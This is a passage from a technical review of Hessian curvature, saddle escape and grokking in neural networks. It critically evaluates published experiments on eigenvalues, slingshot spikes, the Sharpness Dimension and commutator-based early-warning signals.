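This connection breaks when the network has a third weight. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a, b and c, and the loss is ½(abc − s)². The second derivative with respect to a and b is c(2abc − s), and the one with respect to a alone is b²c². Every entry of the Hessian has at least one weight as a factor, so the whole matrix is zero at a = b = c = 0. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls when all three weights grow together, but this decrease first appears in the third derivatives.

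If all three weights start at ε, their common value initially follows dw/dt ≈ sw², and the escape time is about 1/(sε). With s = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000, compared with 7 for the two-weight network.

The bottom eigenvalue near the origin is about −2sw. At the start of this run it is −0.002, and halfway through the plateau it is −0.004. It reaches −0.2 at about time 990, falls to −0.7 just before the network learns its target, and then returns to zero. The eigenvalue is therefore almost zero for most of the plateau and drops sharply at the transition, whereas in the network with two weights it was most negative throughout the plateau and rose at the transition. A researcher who expected the two-weight pattern would mistakenly conclude that this network had been near a flat minimum.

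Several theorems extend this example to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proved, under mild conditions on the data, that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle when there are two matrices. With three or more, some saddles have no negative eigenvalue. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the origin, where all weights are zero, is one of these saddles. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that the time to leave the origin grows without limit as the initial weights shrink.

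What counts is how many layers start small, and the network's total depth matters much less. If c starts at 1 in the toy network while a and b start at ε, the Hessian at (0, 0, 1) again has an eigenvalue of −s, and the wait is again logarithmic. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved the general rule for networks with smooth activations that train on squared error with very small steps. If r layers start at scale ε, and Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs, the escape time is proportional to

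- 1/Γ for r = 1
- (1/Γ) · ln(1/ε) for r = 2
- (1/Γ) · ε^(−(r − 2)) for r = 3 or more

Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed amount to the escape time when two layers are small, multiplies it by ten when three are small, and by a hundred when four are small. The one unknown constant for each r was fitted at a single value of ε, and the resulting predictions for other values closely matched the simulations for r from 1 to 6.

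Rawal and DeWeese point out that the Hessian does not always show these delays. They also found that the staircase in the table does not always occur. If the network has a single output and the target combines several features, all the features start growing together and the network leaves the saddle only once. The toy example has two steps because each product has its own target.

Whether a plateau shows up in the Hessian also depends on which function the Hessian is computed from. Predictive coding is a training method in which a network's internal activity first settles to a low energy, and the weights then change to lower that energy further. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) proved that, for deep linear networks of any depth, the Hessian of the settled energy has a negative eigenvalue at the origin. When started near the origin, SGD took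 longer to escape on the ordinary loss than on the energy, and the gap grew with depth.

### A negative direction that points to the answer

A negative eigenvalue shows only that the loss curves downward in some direction, which may have nothing to do with what the network has yet to learn. The best evidence that this direction can help the network learn comes from phase retrieval, the task of recovering a hidden vector from the absolute values of its projections onto random directions. The vector and its negative fit the measurements equally well, so a random starting guess has almost no slope towards either. The correlation Γ is zero, which puts the problem outside Rawal and DeWeese's theory, and early progress has to come from curvature.

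*From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) uses methods from statistical physics to follow the Hessian spectrum as gradient descent tries to recover a hidden vector from measurements. For vectors with very many dimensions and the paper's loss function, the Hessian at a random start has no eigenvector that correlates with the hidden vector when there are fewer than 1.13 measurements per dimension. Above 6.55 measurements per dimension, the bad minima that would otherwise trap gradient descent become saddles with exactly one direction of negative curvature. That direction points towards the hidden vector, and gradient descent finds it.

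Between the two values, the Hessian at the start has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the hidden vector, but this negative curvature disappears during training. The overlap with the hidden vector starts at about 1/√N in N dimensions and grows exponentially, so it needs a time of order log N to become large. But the negative curvature lasts for a time that doesn't depend on N. With about 5 measurements per dimension, it is gone by time 3 in the paper's units. If N is large enough, training gets stuck before the overlap becomes large.

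At the sizes people simulate, log N is small and the search often escapes in time. In one successful run with 2,048 dimensions and 3.1 measurements per dimension, the loss fell quickly and then stayed on a plateau for most of the simulation. From the start, a single negative eigenvalue was separate from the rest, and its eigenvector pointed towards the answer. At the end, the loss was zero and all the eigenvalues were positive. The eigenvector therefore showed the direction of escape long before the plateau ended, but the appearance of the negative eigenvalue did not mark when the escape happened.

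Bonnaire and colleagues also changed where the search started. When it started exactly along the bottom eigenvector, it recovered the hidden vector from about 2.1 measurements per dimension. When they kept the guess at right angles to the hidden vector until the loss levelled off, and only then released it, recovery needed about 5.5. These experiments change how much the search can use the early negative direction, so they are better evidence of cause than any match in timing. However, the first requires knowing which loss function produces the useful direction, and the second requires knowing the hidden vector itself.

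Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proved a related result for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few hidden directions in the data. Some of these directions produce no slope in the loss, and the network cannot learn them in any fixed number of steps. When the number of examples per dimension is above a threshold, but not below it, the Hessian after those steps has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector correlates with the unlearned directions. The main group of eigenvalues may extend below zero on either side of the threshold, so the sign of the smallest eigenvalue is not enough to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

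For a single neuron on phase retrieval, the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per dimension, which matches simulations. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5. With 17.5 examples per dimension, the neuron grokked. Its training loss fell while its test loss stayed near its starting value, and the test loss dropped only later, when the neuron aligned with the hidden direction. The theory also explains why generalization takes longer near the threshold, where the negative eigenvalue lies closer to the main group.

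Montanari and Wang's proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. They hypothesize that the negative direction then drives the later learning, and they support this with a heuristic argument and simulations. A simpler case is fully solvable. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, trained a network with squared activations to imitate another one, using each example once. On the plateau, the overlaps between the two networks' neurons grew exponentially, as in the toy network, and the Hessian of the expected loss had at least one negative eigenvalue. The escape time depended mostly on the neuron that happened to start with the largest overlap, so extra neurons shortened it only by a constant factor.

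### A plateau in a small transformer

The analyses of phase retrieval and related problems concern networks with a single trained layer and random inputs. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, looked for the same pattern in a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights. Each six-character string in the training data has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector can do no better than give the K answers equal probability, for a loss of ln K, or about 3.0 when K = 20. A network that uses the selector can reduce the loss to zero.

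The transformer's loss reached ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to several thousand, and then dropped to nearly zero. The number of answers, K, set the height of the plateau but had no effect on its length. With 10,000 total examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36, and with 20,000 it lasted about 3,950. The transformer learned the selector for different strings at about the same time. Halfway through the plateau, none of 200 sampled strings had reached 80% accuracy, and by one and a half times the plateau's length, nearly all had at K = 10.

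For K = 20, the Hessian's top eigenvalue was about 2.8 on the plateau and its bottom eigenvalue was about −0.005. The top eigenvalue jumped to between 30 and 80 at the transition, and the bottom eigenvalue was about +0.0001 after convergence. Sahasrabudhe interprets this as slow movement along a nearly flat saddle, ending at the first true minimum of the run. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, which is also evidence against the idea that the network was stuck in a local minimum until noise pushed it out.

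The measured eigenvalue is too small to explain the timing by itself. With plain gradient descent and the paper's usual learning rate of 0.001, displacement along a direction with curvature −0.005 grows by a factor of 1.000005 per step, so it would take 200,000 steps to grow 2.7-fold. The plateau lasted only a few thousand steps. The network was trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), which rescales the updates, and this may explain the difference. The escape could also have resembled that of the network with three weights, where the bottom eigenvalue at any moment poorly predicts how much longer the plateau will last. Measuring the preconditioned Hessian would help distinguish these explanations.

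The evidence for negative curvature on the plateau is stronger than the evidence that it disappeared afterwards. Sahasrabudhe used 50 rounds of power iteration per eigenvalue. If this included the usual shift by the top eigenvalue, each round amplified a direction with curvature −0.005 only 2.805/2.8 times as much as one with curvature 0. The difference is about 9% after 50 rounds, which is small when hundreds of thousands of nearly flat directions also contribute to the estimate. An unfinished power iteration always gives a value above the true bottom eigenvalue. The negative value on the plateau is therefore good evidence of negative curvature, at least on the batch of 512 examples used, but the tiny positive value afterwards does not show that all negative directions had disappeared. Repeating the measurement with other batch sizes and up to 200 rounds gave the same signs, which adds some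 support, but 200 rounds are still few for a gap this small.

Like most of the paper's results, the eigenvalues come from one seed, and only from runs that made the transition. A two-layer linear network that stayed at ln K for all 30,000 steps on the same task could have served as a control, since its bottom eigenvalue would show whether a network that never escapes looks any different. A simpler measure gave earlier warning of the transition. Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors within a batch and recorded how much the loss rose. On average, shuffling began to raise the loss about halfway through the plateau, long before the ordinary loss moved.

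### Multi-task grokking

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) includes runs that never generalized. Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 303,000 weights on addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, using half of all possible pairs of numbers. Xu varied the weight decay, trained three seeds at each setting, and counted a task as generalized when its test accuracy first reached 90%.

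| Weight decay | Bottom eigenvalue, mean ± spread over seeds | Mean step at which multiplication generalized |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −63.4 ± 11.9 | 13,133 |
| 0.5 | −35.7 ± 6.1 | 16,200 |
| 0.1 | −17.4 ± 7.9 | 98,833 |
| 0 | −49.5 ± 15.6 | never |

Among the runs that generalized, a more negative eigenvalue was associated with faster grokking, as the saddle picture predicts. The runs without weight decay never generalized, even though their eigenvalue was more negative than at weight decay 0.5 and its spread overlapped with that of the fastest runs.

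The relationship also fails when the task changes. Xu trained the same architecture on three tasks at once, with x² + y² as the added task. At weight decay 1.0, the bottom eigenvalue reached only −10 to −19, about the same as in the two-task runs at weight decay 0.1. Those two-task runs needed about 98,000 steps, while the three-task runs learned each task in 12,300 to 30,500 steps. Similar eigenvalues can therefore occur with very different waiting times, even in nearly identical networks. Weight decay changes both the eigenvalue and the waiting time, so it could produce the correlation in the table without one causing the other.

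Xu also measured the eigenvalue separately for each task's loss, and reports that the task with more negative curvature midway through training tends to generalize first. At weight decay 1.0, this held for two of the three seeds:

| Seed | Multiplication | Addition | First to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −35.0 | −22.8 | Multiplication |
| 137 | −17.4 | −22.9 | Multiplication |
| 2024 | −35.1 | −21.4 | Multiplication |

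Multiplication generalized first in all three seeds, so always guessing multiplication would have predicted the order better than the eigenvalue did. The two tasks also generalized only about 200 steps apart on average, after some 13,000 steps, which is close to the 100 or 200 steps between Xu's saved checkpoints. A useful test would need tasks with clearly different learning times, in an order that varies between seeds.

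Xu concludes from the runs without weight decay that negative curvature is "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking. Those runs give some support for "not sufficient", since they had negative curvature and did not grok. But they lasted 50,000 to 250,000 steps, far fewer than Power and colleagues' division run needed to generalize without weight decay, so they might have grokked with more training.

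The data do not show that negative curvature is necessary for grokking. That would require runs without negative curvature that failed to generalize, but every run in the table had it, including the three that did not grok as well as the nine that did. Negative eigenvalues are also so common in partly trained networks that finding one before grokking is no surprise. Any claim of necessity would have to say how negative the eigenvalue must be, because −0.002 was enough at the start in the toy network with three weights.

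A direct test would remove the part of each update that lies along the Hessian eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues and check whether grokking slows down. A control would remove an equally large part along random directions. Xu removed parts of the gradient, but chose them by their relation to the path that training took through weight space, so the experiment does not isolate the role of negative curvature.

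### Whether −63 is the bottom eigenvalue

A more basic doubt about Xu's numbers is that the method may not find the most negative eigenvalue. Xu describes it as power iteration on the negated Hessian and mentions no shift. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, and negating a matrix does not change which one that is. If a Hessian's top eigenvalue is 100 and its bottom one is −5, negation turns them into −100 and 5, and power iteration still converges to the direction of the first.

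The reported value depends on how the program reads the result. If it uses the length of the output vector, it gets 100, treats this as the largest eigenvalue of the negated matrix, and reports a bottom eigenvalue of −100, which is actually the top eigenvalue with the wrong sign. If the program keeps the sign, it reports +100, which is obviously wrong for a saddle, so the researcher would notice the error. Subtracting 100 from every diagonal entry first moves the two eigenvalues to 0 and −105, and power iteration then correctly finds −105.

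Xu's reported values are negative. If the program kept the sign, they are evidence of negative curvature, because a matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot produce them. The bottom eigenvalue would then normally have to be larger in magnitude than the top one, which is unusual after the first steps of training, according to measurements by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues. If the program used the length, the values could be top eigenvalues, and the trend with weight decay would be a trend in sharpness.

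The sizes of the eigenvalues are another reason for doubt. Sahasrabudhe's transformer was twice as large and also trained with AdamW, but its bottom eigenvalue on the plateau was about 10,000 times smaller in magnitude than Xu's. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other. The runs without weight decay are harder to explain, because they fit their training data, and fitting shrinks the errors that make eigenvalues negative. A value of −50 would have to come from early in training, or from outputs with extremely strong curvature with respect to the weights.

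Xu acknowledges that the results of power iteration depend on the starting vector and on whether the iteration has converged. The Lanczos algorithm would resolve this uncertainty with little extra computation, because a single run estimates both ends of the spectrum. If the reported bottom eigenvalue has the same magnitude as the top one at most checkpoints, the program has probably found the top one twice.

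## Curvature before and during grokking

Researchers have tracked several curvature measures other than the bottom eigenvalue through grokking runs. Some spike or fall when the network starts to generalize, and others change long before. All the grokking experiments below use small networks on artificial tasks. The timing of most signals roughly fits grokking, but few of the experiments include runs that could show whether a signal is specific to it.

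### Noise in the weights

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer on arithmetic tasks in *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024). The model needed strong weight decay to grok, and its training loss oscillated strongly in the process. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training, together with weight decay, smoothed the training loss and made grokking at least 50% faster than existing methods on seven arithmetic tasks.

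The noise acts on the Hessian because random displacements with variance σ² per weight raise the average loss by about σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. Training with noise therefore favours regions where the trace is low. In the toy network with output ab, the trace is a² + b² everywhere, and the average loss under noise is exactly

½(ab − 1)² + (σ²/2)(a² + b²) + σ⁴/2

The middle term is the usual penalty on large weights, so adding noise to this network is the same as adding weight decay. Larger networks are more complicated, but the speed-up alone does not show whether lower curvature or smaller weights helped. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing runs with and without noise whose weights have the same overall size.

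### The slingshot effect

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found a more severe instability in a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights, trained on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The model fitted its training data by about step 300, but its validation accuracy began improving only after step 100,000.

After the network had fitted its training data, the norm of its last layer's weights went through repeated cycles, each called a slingshot. In each cycle, the norm grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low, then the loss spiked and the norm levelled off. The network's internal features barely changed while the norm was growing, but changed quickly at the spike. Validation accuracy usually jumped at the same time.

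The measure of curvature was uᵀHu/‖u‖², where u is the latest weight update and H is the Hessian. It gives the curvature along the direction of that update. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it peaked briefly when the norm stopped growing and then settled back down. It can't exceed the Hessian's top eigenvalue, so a peak shows that the top eigenvalue was at least that high. But the measure can also rise because the updates turn towards a direction that already had high curvature.

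Thilak and colleagues suspected that curvature caused the spikes. Adam divides each weight's update by its gradient size plus a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸. For a simplified version of this rule on a quadratic loss, they showed that convergence is guaranteed if the top eigenvalue is below 2ε/η. With a learning rate η of 0.001, this threshold is 0.00002, whereas the limit for plain gradient descent is 2,000. Training may still converge above 2ε/η, but this is not guaranteed, so they predicted that raising ε would remove the slingshots.

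Smaller values of ε produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. With the largest value, 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and had not generalized after 500,000 steps. Without explicit regularization, grokking almost always happened at the start of a slingshot.

Slingshots therefore coincide well with grokking, but they are not specific to it. A single run often has several, and they also occur in image classification, on synthetic data and in deep linear networks. Changing ε also affects every update in which the gradients are small, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature.

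### Rounding errors behind the spikes

Liu and colleagues trace the spikes to the rounding error described earlier, which sets the gradient on the correct class to zero once the margin passes about 16 but leaves the much smaller gradients on the wrong classes. In exact arithmetic, the gradients over all classes add up to zero, so the average of the last layer's weight vectors (one per class) stays fixed. After the rounding, the sum is no longer zero, and each step pushes the average weight vector and the average feature vector away from each other. The two drifts reinforce each other, so both averages grow exponentially.

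This growth also spreads out the examples within each class, until some examples' margins fall below 16 again and their correct-class gradients suddenly reappear. Meanwhile, Adam has been dividing by a running average of tiny gradients, so its effective learning rate can approach η/ε, which is 100,000 at common settings. The resulting update was typically about 50 times larger than the previous epoch's and returned the loss to the level of random guessing.

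To test this explanation, they computed only the loss in double precision and left the weights in single precision, and the spikes disappeared. The network and its exact loss function are the same in both versions, so the shape of the loss surface alone cannot explain the spikes.

The peak in curvature may also result from the loss spike. With two classes, the confidence factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0000001 at a margin of 16 and 0.25 at a margin of 0, so curvature should jump whenever a confident network suddenly loses confidence, whatever the cause.

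In modular division, Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy jumped at each spike. They cite a theoretical estimate that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. The large, accidental updates may therefore have moved the network to a generalizing solution in this setting. If so, the curvature peak would coincide with generalization because the same rounding error causes both.

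### The Sharpness Dimension

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure called the Sharpness Dimension. It depends on every eigenvalue, whereas "sharpness" usually means the top eigenvalue alone.

As on the one-dimensional bowl, a step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue α by 1 − ηα. Two nearby copies of the network therefore move closer together along eigenvectors with eigenvalues between 0 and 2/η, and farther apart along those with eigenvalues that are negative or above 2/η.

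To get the Sharpness Dimension, we take the logarithm of each factor, sort the logarithms from largest to smallest, and add them up for as long as the total is not negative. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the sorted logarithms, and j is the largest number of them whose sum is at least zero, then

Sharpness Dimension = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ)/|λⱼ₊₁|

It is 0 if even the largest logarithm is negative, and equals the number of weights if the total never becomes negative. Here is an example with five weights and a learning rate of 0.1, for which the stability limit 2/η is 20:

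| Eigenvalue | Size of factor | Logarithm | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.278 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.521 |

The total stays positive for four directions, and 0.172/0.693 is about 0.25, so the dimension is about 4.25. The full definition also averages over random batches and takes the largest value of each logarithm over the attractor, the set of weights among which the optimizer keeps moving after long training. In practice, Tuci and colleagues estimate the dimension from the Hessian at a single checkpoint.

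They also proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss anywhere on the attractor. The bound grows with the square root of the Sharpness Dimension and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. With the roughly 3,760 training examples in their grokking experiments, the bound is below the largest possible loss only if the dimension is below about 235, and a further logarithmic factor normally lowers this threshold.

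The experiments used two-layer networks with 32 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 97 using SGD with momentum and weight decay. Measurements were taken at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints over 20,000 epochs. The Sharpness Dimension correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy about as well as, or better than, the trace and the top eigenvalue, which were less stable and did worse in one configuration.

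A correlation within one run is a weak test of timing. The gap mostly shrinks during training, so any quantity that steadily declines will correlate with it, even if nothing special happens to that quantity at the transition.

Their runs with a three-layer network are more informative. In one, the Sharpness Dimension rose while test accuracy was climbing slowly, fell sharply as test accuracy jumped, and rose again after it reached 100%. The trace, the top eigenvalue and the other measures declined throughout. Another run showed a similar pattern, and a third had a sharp drop visible on a close look at the transition. The Sharpness Dimension therefore marked the moment of grokking better than the trace or top eigenvalue, but in only a few runs with different settings.

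All the runs in the main comparison grokked, so these results do not test whether a network that memorized and never generalized would show the same drop. The dimension also rises after grokking, so it can be high when generalization is perfect.

The sharp drop in the Sharpness Dimension may also reflect a closer fit to the training data, because negative eigenvalues tend to shrink toward zero as the training errors shrink. With a learning rate of 0.1, an eigenvalue of −0.01 raises the running total by about 0.001, while an eigenvalue of 0.000001 lowers it by only 0.0000001. A single slightly negative eigenvalue can therefore offset about 10,000 nearly flat directions. If it becomes slightly positive, the dimension can fall by thousands while the trace and the top eigenvalue barely change. Plotting the dimension against training loss, for runs that grok and runs that do not, would test this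 explanation.

The calculation also uses I − ηH, which omits momentum and weight decay, although the two-layer networks were trained with both. Weight decay of strength γ multiplies displacements in every flat direction by 1 − ηγ. The combined effect over thousands of flat directions could lower the dimension considerably.

The Hessian spectrum is also easy to confuse with the spectra in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), which studied networks that lost their ability to generalize long after grokking. The eigenvalues in that paper come from each layer's weight matrix, so they describe the weights rather than the curvature of the loss.

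### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

The measures discussed so far change around the time of grokking. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict grokking from the beginning of the training loss curve. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each, they removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and calculated the energy of the remainder, which measures how strongly the loss oscillated. They compared this energy with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

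Networks in the experiments could fit the training data within 300 steps but take about 7,000 to generalize, so a reliable signal at step 400 would save a lot of computation. With half of all equations in the training set, oscillation energy and generalization formed similar patterns over the grid of settings. But high learning rates also increased the oscillations without necessarily leading to generalization. The definition of grokking also included every run that generalized, even without a delay, so the energy might predict only whether a network learns the task.

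To connect the oscillations with curvature, they considered training with infinitely small steps. The loss L then falls at a rate of ‖g‖², where g is the gradient, and this rate changes according to

d²L/dt² = 2gᵀHg = 2Σλᵢ(g·vᵢ)²

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and the vᵢ its eigenvectors. Curvature therefore determines how quickly the descent slows down. But the loss can never rise under infinitely small steps, so this formula does not explain oscillations. They come from the finite size of real steps, and their strength depends on the learning rate and the optimizer as well as on the Hessian.

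Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also found that, for most of training, the top eigenvalue was large and the bottom one was close to zero, turning negative during slingshots. They conclude that a grokking network's Hessian has a large condition number, the ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues, and that this slows training. But nearly all large networks have eigenvalues close to zero, and therefore a huge condition number. In the toy network, the condition number is infinite at every minimum, including the one that gradient descent reaches quickly. The slingshots also continued after the network had generalized, so a negative bottom eigenvalue is a poor marker of the transition.

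They warn that more research is needed to find out whether the disturbed loss surface causes the later generalization. Their prediction method does not depend on the answer, but it needs testing on new settings with an energy threshold chosen in advance.

### Two gradient steps in either order

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to find an early warning of grokking. Xu takes a gradient step on one batch of data and then another on a second batch, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights.

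Suppose batches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B at the current weights θ. After a step on A, the weights are at θ − ηg_A, where the gradient on B is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B then leads to

θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order, the weights end at

θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The two end points therefore differ by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which is called the commutator. Xu divides its length by the lengths of the two individual steps:

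defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖) ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)

This takes four gradient computations and no explicit Hessian. Xu repeats it with nine pairs of batches at each checkpoint and reports the median.

The defect depends on both curvature and the size of the gradients. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient, but the denominator contains the product of two, so if both gradients halve while the Hessians stay the same, the defect doubles.

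A rise in the defect can be misleading because it can happen while the curvature stays constant. Let batch A have the loss ½x² and batch B the loss ½(x + y)², so that both are zero at the origin and have constant curvature. At the point (d, d), the gradients are (d, 0) and (2d, 2d), and the defect is exactly 1/(2d). It rises 100-fold, from 0.5 at d = 1 to 50 at d = 0.01, only because the weights are closer to the minimum.

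With the cross-entropy loss that Xu uses, both the Hessian and the gradients shrink as the model grows more confident, and these effects partly cancel in the defect. To see how much of a rise in the defect comes from curvature, researchers would also need to report the gradient norms and ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ separately.

### Lead times in modular arithmetic

Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of all pairs of numbers. At the usual settings, four operations grokked: addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b². Xu defines the onset of the signal as the first step at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. In all 12 runs (three seeds for each of the four operations), the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps. The networks generalized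 after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps.

Xu points out that the onset would be very unlikely to come before generalization in all 12 runs if it were equally likely to fall before or after. This test is too easy, because a grokking network by definition fits its training data before it generalizes. Anything that changes when the training loss becomes small would also pass.

In the control runs, on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, the networks never generalized fully, but their defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value. In the runs that grokked, it rose to between 500 and 2,000 times that value. The size of the rise separates the two groups only in hindsight, because the curves overlap early on. Xu also reports that the defect accelerated to a comparable extent when the four grokking operations were trained without weight decay, though those networks did not generalize. Xu concludes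 that the rise in the defect cannot predict which networks will grok.

The defect does not have to rise above Xu's threshold for grokking to occur, although Xu calls this onset a necessary precondition. In a larger experiment with six learning rates, only 43 of the 72 runs on the four operations that grokked had a detectable onset. At high learning rates, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, compared with 10,000 at low ones, and the onset came at about the same time as generalization, if at all.

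### Lead times in Dyck languages and SCAN

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* extends the experiment to two other tasks, using strong weight decay in all the main runs. In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 weights trains on only 50 strings of parentheses and predicts how many are still open at each position. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million weights trains on 2,048 examples and translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

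The onset came before generalization in every run that had both, which includes nearly all the runs that grokked. But for a given learning rate, it says little about when a particular seed will generalize:

| Task | Learning rate | Onset step, by seed | Step of generalization, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 / 200 / 200 | 2,900 / 4,400 / 7,500 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 13,500 / 1,000 / 9,000 | 29,000 / 44,000 / 32,000 |
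| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000 / 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,800 / 16,000 / 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 700 / 1,700 / 1,000 | 6,500 / 7,000 / 7,200 |

In the Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the onset was at step 200 for all three seeds, although one seed took more than twice as long as another to generalize. The defect was measured every 100 steps in these runs, so step 200 falls within the three measurements that define its early value. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the order was reversed, with the seed that had the earliest onset generalizing last. The signal therefore fails the timing test, because its onset generally does not shift with the transition across seeds.

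The paper's main quantitative result is that lead time grows as a power of the time to generalization, with an exponent of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for the Dyck task. Because these exponents are above 1, the warning covers a larger share of training in slower runs, up to 97%.

However, a warning signal that always appeared at the same step would produce this pattern too. If it appeared at step 1,000, the warning would cover 50% of the training before generalization for a network that generalizes at step 2,000, and 99% for one that generalizes at step 100,000. If we keep the generalization times of the 11 SCAN runs in the fit but replace every measured onset with step 1,000, the exponent is 1.21 and the formula explains 98.5% of the variation, compared with 1.18 and 99.0% for the measured onsets. The power law is therefore very weak evidence that the defect tracks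 an approaching transition.

The lead times also depend on how generalization is defined. In the table, it means at least 98% test accuracy in three consecutive measurements. A second analysis in the same paper uses the first step with at least 95% accuracy. For the Dyck task at a learning rate of 0.001, this shortens the leads from 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps to 400, 1,200 and 800. For SCAN at 0.0001, they shrink from 5,300–6,200 steps to 1,500–2,300.

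That analysis reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. A false positive would be a control run in which the defect rose but the network did not generalize, and the modular arithmetic experiments had several.

### Is the commutator outside the training subspace?

Xu also claims that the curvature behind the defect grows almost entirely in directions the network does not move in. To test this, Xu found the few directions that account for most of the movement of the attention weights during training, and measured what fraction of the commutator lies outside them. The fraction was about 1.000 in all 36 combinations of operation, weight decay and seed.

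This result is what chance would give, so almost any vector would pass the test. A random direction among P weights has on average K/P of its squared length in a K-dimensional subspace. For the 24 dimensions and 290,000 weights in this experiment, that is 0.008%, so the part outside the subspace has 0.99996 of the full length. For 8 dimensions and 303,000 weights, about the size of the multi-task network discussed earlier, it is only 0.003%.

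Xu compares the result with random subspaces of the same size. The part of the commutator inside the training subspace was 1.8 to 2.9 times as long as the part inside a random one, although both parts were tiny. The commutator therefore lies slightly more along the directions of training than chance would predict. Xu takes this as confirmation that the commutator is outside the training subspace for a real geometric reason, but it is evidence against that claim.

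Some of this excess may arise because Xu built the subspace only from attention weights, which make up about 45% of the network. If the commutator lay entirely in the attention weights but were otherwise random, its projection onto the subspace would be about 1.5 times as long as that of an equally long random vector spread across all the network's weights.

In another analysis, Xu builds a subspace from the leading singular vectors of the current weight matrices and finds that it contains nearly all of the commutator. The claim that curvature grows "orthogonally" to learning therefore also depends on which directions we take to represent learning.

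### Interventions on the commutator

In the modular arithmetic experiments, Xu kept the part of each gradient inside the training subspace and weakened the part outside it. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. As a control, Xu used random subspaces instead. Partial weakening then made almost no difference, which Xu interprets as evidence that the particular directions matter.

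The control is too weak to show this. Nearly the whole gradient lies outside a random 16-dimensional subspace, so weakening the outside part by 75% shrinks the whole gradient to about a quarter of its size. Adam divides by recent gradient size, which mostly cancels the change. When the outside part was removed entirely, the random subspaces also prevented grokking, because no network could learn the task by moving in only 16 directions. These experiments show that the network needs to move outside the training subspace, but nearly all the directions with ordinary curvature are also outside it.

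Xu also kicked the weights along the commutator direction, by 50 to 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs generalized after about 3,200 steps, no faster than without kicks, whether the kicks followed the commutator or a random direction. Moving the weights along the commutator need not raise the curvature around them, so this only indirectly tests whether more curvature would help.

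On the other two tasks, some perturbations did speed up grokking. In SCAN, repeated noise led to generalization after about 8,500 steps. The unmodified seeds took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so this is about 11% faster than the fastest of them, not 32% as the paper states. A single large kick prevented grokking within the time allowed. In the Dyck task, a kick shortened the time from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and suppressing movement outside the training subspace lengthened it to 4,500. Two of the three unmodified seeds at the same learning rate took 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so the slowdown is within the normal variation between seeds.

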